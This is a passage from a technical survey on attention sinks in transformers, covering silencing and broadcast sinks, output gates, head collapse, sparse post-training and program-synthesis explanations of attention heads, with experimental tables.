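Fesser and colleagues looked for both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, usually with an extra class token that summarises the image. In DINOv2-G, a large pretrained model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a rank close to one.

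Interventions confirmed that silencing sinks and broadcast sinks do different things. Setting a sink's value to zero barely changed the final patch vectors for silencing sinks but changed them substantially for broadcast sinks. Giving a silencing sink an ordinary value, or blocking attention to it, changed the final vectors much more than setting its value to zero.

Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The heads tested therefore broadcast mostly the same vector for every image, so the sink acts more like a constant bias than a channel for information about the image. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggested the same role for the first token in gpt-oss.

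### What a gate does to each kind

Fesser and colleagues studied how gating affects sinks by training four image models of the same size for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). One was ordinary, and another had an output gate for each dimension, the design that worked best for Qiu and colleagues.

The other two had a "global pathway". In each layer, it computes one weighted average over all tokens and adds the result to every token through a separate gate, so the model can share information without a sink. A penalty on what the attention outputs have in common encourages the model to use this pathway.

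Fesser and colleagues counted a head as having a sink when at least 90 percent of tokens put at least half their attention on the same token. The scores are for image classification (ImageNet) and labelling image regions (ADE20K and VOC).

| Model | Silencing sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | All sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
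| Output gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The gate removed the silencing sinks, as expected, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that once heads can silence themselves directly, the model shifts more of its shared computation into broadcast sinks.

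The increase in broadcast sinks is more reliable than the decrease in silencing sinks. Under a stricter rule that counts a sink only if it receives at least half of every token's attention, the ordinary model had only 0.02 silencing sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56. The counts come from one training run per design, and even 3.88 sinks is only about 1 percent of the 368 heads examined.

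Another, simpler explanation for the increase is that the count classifies a sink by the length of its value vector and ignores the gate. In an ordinary model, a head that falls silent by attending to one token needs that token's value vector to be short. In a gated model, the head can close its gate and leave the value vector at full length, so the count would record a broadcast sink even though the head broadcasts nothing.

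Something similar happened in Wang's language models, where a value gate closed on the first token instead of the token's value vector shrinking. Fesser and colleagues ran their interventions on pretrained models without gates, so their results don't rule this out. Measuring the sinks after the gate, or repeating the interventions on the gated model, would settle the question.

### Why a cleaner map doesn't mean a simpler head

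A related experiment shows that a sink can vanish from an attention map while the model still broadcasts one token's content to all the others through a path the map doesn't show. On the broadcast task, Fesser and colleagues added the global pathway to the two-layer model. Without the penalty, the most-attended token in the second layer still received 91 percent of the attention. With the penalty, this fell to 6 percent, but the error hardly changed, at 0.144 compared with 0.140.

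Registers, extra learned tokens that some vision transformers add to every image, have a similar effect. In DINOv2-G with registers, they absorb most of the attention that previously went to sinks among the patches and the class token. The map of the image looks cleaner, but most registers act as silencing sinks and a smaller group act as broadcast sinks.

Fewer sinks didn't make the image models better either. The model with the fewest sinks scored worst on all three tests, although it also started training with a different scale on its layer outputs, which may have contributed. The model with all three changes scored best on ADE20K and VOC, and it had slightly more sinks than the ordinary model.

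*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a similar problem with SoLU, an activation function meant to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Neurons came to represent fewer unrelated concepts, but the normalisation step let the model keep its overlapping features in another form.

### How far this applies to language models

The increase in sinks may not occur in language models, where output gates nearly eliminated the first-token sink. In addition, sinks are already common in ordinary language models, whereas the ordinary image model had fewer than one per image.

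Most sinks in language models seem to be the silencing kind. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) finds that the value matrix maps the sink's nearly constant vector to almost zero. The first token also can't gather information from the text, because it can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, that token can pass on only a constant. In a vision transformer, every token can attend to the whole image, so any of them could collect information and pass it on.

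Later tokens in a language model don't have this limitation. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks can become local sinks and often collect information from the text before them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that also process audio and video, finds that sinks' value vectors are short but not uniformly suppressed, and proposes that they give heads a shared direction to pass on.

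Gated language models could therefore have broadcast sinks that the usual measurements miss. The figures from Qiu and colleagues, for example, cover only the first token. In the gated image model, the class token accounted for about half of the sinks, so counting only that token would have missed the rest.

Some sink-like attention appears to survive both kinds of change in released models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6, which has output gates, repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states. Fu and colleagues report that in DeepSeek-V4, which has sink logits, the first token can still receive substantial attention.

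In the six layers of gpt-oss-20b that attend most to the first token, that token's value vector is at least as long as usual. By Fesser and colleagues' criteria, this attention looks more like broadcasting than silencing, but nobody seems to have tested this by replacing the value vector.

### Head collapse

Abstention also affects how a model divides work among its heads. Fu and colleagues find that a fixed minority of heads in each layer stays active while many of the others remain nearly silent. They call this head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models that send most tokens to a few experts. Earlier studies found that removing more than a quarter of a model's heads can leave its accuracy intact.

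One measure of a head's importance is how far it is open, averaged over all tokens. With an output gate, openness is the gate's value. In ordinary models and those with a sink logit, it is one minus the attention weight on the sink. The imbalance within a layer is the standard deviation of its heads' importance scores divided by their mean.

Neither sink logits nor output gates prevent head collapse. Fu and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. They also trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with each kind of attention. The imbalance among heads grew during training in all of them, earliest and most sharply in the gated models.

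Their explanation is that heads can specialise only once they have a working gate. An output gate is present from the first training step, whereas a model with a sink logit must first learn to put weight on the sink. An ordinary model must learn both to put weight on the first token and to shrink that token's value.

To counter the collapse, they added a loss term that penalises imbalance within each layer. The table gives average scores on ten tests.

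| Parameters | Ordinary | Sink logit | Output gate | Ordinary, balanced | Sink logit, balanced | Output gate, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 | 40.82 | 41.11 | 41.35 |
| 1B | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 | 43.35 | 43.75 | 43.98 |
| 2B | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 | 46.83 | 46.50 | 47.70 |

Balancing raised the average in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points, and improved prediction on held-out text each time. At 2 billion parameters, it helped the ordinary model more than a sink logit or a gate did.

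The differences between the kinds of attention are less reliable. At 1 billion parameters, the sink logit and the gate have higher averages than ordinary attention only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the ordinary model scored 47 percent. Without BoolQ, the ordinary model has the highest average of the three unbalanced models.

The importance score measures how open a head is, not how much it contributes to the model's output. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is nearly silent except after an apostrophe, so it would get a low score even if the model relied on it there. The score also ignores the size of the head's values and output matrix. A head that is 10 percent open but writes vectors ten times as long contributes as much as a fully open one.

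It is also unclear whether collapse is bad for interpretability. If only a few heads matter, a researcher has fewer to explain. Balancing spreads activity over more heads and makes the pattern depend more on the dataset. This could make each head more specialised, or it could just give the researcher more heads to study. Fu and colleagues tested performance, not ease of interpretation. Kong and colleagues found that heads were less redundant under differential attention, but that doesn't establish that each head is easier to understand.

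### Direct tests of interpretability

The most useful test would compare two language models that differ only in their attention formula. Researchers could count the heads needed to explain the same behaviour in each. They could also use dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal vectors into a larger set of features that people can often name.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published this kind of comparison for output gates, sink logits or differential attention, and probably not for sigmoid attention either. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a gated one, but they studied error signals and outliers rather than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares three ways of training models to be interpretable (SoLU, sparse weights and sparse attention), but none of them is a remedy for forced mixing.

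The closest evidence for sink logits comes from Gao and colleagues, who added one to each head in some of their weight-sparse models. They report that this made the attention circuits cleaner with little effect on prediction error, but the text gives no number for the improvement.

Their usual measure is the number of connections in the smallest circuit that can perform a task, averaged over 20 simple Python tasks. They find each circuit by removing as much of the model as possible while keeping the error below a fixed limit. By this measure, circuits in weight-sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict equally well. That advantage comes from setting most weights to zero and is not evidence about the sink logit's effect.

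A circuit can also be readable without a sink logit. One of their clearest examples, from a model without sink logits, uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether each is single or double. A head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

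The result may not apply to normal language models. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and each head has just 16 dimensions. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

The circuits also may not be faithful to the models. Gao and colleagues test them by replacing each removed part with its average activity, and they call this test imperfect. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), cites a post titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

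### Making attention sparse after training

There is stronger evidence for a change that switches off individual connections between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a trained model and add a gate for every pair of query token and visible token:

y = g₁a₁v₁ + g₂a₂v₂ + … + gₙaₙvₙ

Each gate gⱼ is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is a sigmoid of the match between query and key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping prediction error close to that of the original model.

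The softmax weights aⱼ aren't rescaled after a gate closes, so this method lets a head abstain and also remove attention noise. In Case A (one relevant token and 1,000 irrelevant ones), a head could close the gates on all the irrelevant tokens and keep the relevant token's weight at 0.129. In Case B (1,001 irrelevant tokens), it could close every gate. An output gate can't remove only the irrelevant tokens, as Case A requires, and a value gate can't do so for one query without affecting other queries.

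Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B, leaving only 0.22 percent of connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent in OLMo. Prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to a target of 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to a target of 2.29 for OLMo. In GPT-2's 64-token sequences, an average head kept far fewer than one connection open per query token, so most heads output exactly zero most of the time.

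They then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. On several other tasks, the sparse versions of the two models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

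They also compared the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 using cross-layer transcoders, a form of dictionary learning that replaces the feed-forward blocks with features and traces how one feature affects another. For each link between features, they measured which attention heads carried the effect. Explaining 90 percent of the effect took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

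The reduction in connections is partly a result of the method, because training had already closed more than 99 percent of them. The reduction in heads is more informative because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads. However, Draye and colleagues compared each sparse model with the original, not with a model given the same further training without the penalty.

This is good evidence that removing most connections can simplify circuits, but it doesn't show that an output gate or sink logit would do the same. Either change can silence a whole head, but it leaves all the head's connections in place whenever the head is active.

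### Programs that imitate heads

Another way to explain a head is to write a short program that reproduces its attention map. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest weights to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude wrote a Python program that predicts the head's attention from the text alone, then revised it once after seeing the program's best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

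Each program is scored by how closely its predicted attention weights match the head's real ones. The score is the sum of the smaller of the two weights for every pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 100 percent. The best program in the library for each head scored an average of 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. That program was usually written for a different head.

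Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs capture what the heads do by using them in place of the models' real attention weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent. With programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of the heads had been replaced.

Attention sinks inflate the overlap scores. If a head puts 90 percent of its weight on a first token whose value is nearly zero, a program that always attends to the first token would score 0.9/1.1, or 82 percent. But it would not account for the other 10 percent of the weight, which produces almost all of the head's output. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads they replaced first are largely sinks. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with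 programs.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the scores rise from GPT-2 to Llama because heads in larger models are more specialized. Sinks could also help explain the rise, since Gu and colleagues found them in more of the heads in Llama 3 8B than in GPT2-XL.

All four models that Hayes and colleagues studied use ordinary softmax, so it is unknown how well the method works on modified heads. Without first-token sinks, the scores might fall even if the heads were easier to understand, because the programs would have to predict the weights that matter. For a head with an output gate, a program would also have to predict when the gate opens, which the attention map doesn't show. Differential heads would need a different score, since the overlap formula doesn't work with negative weights.
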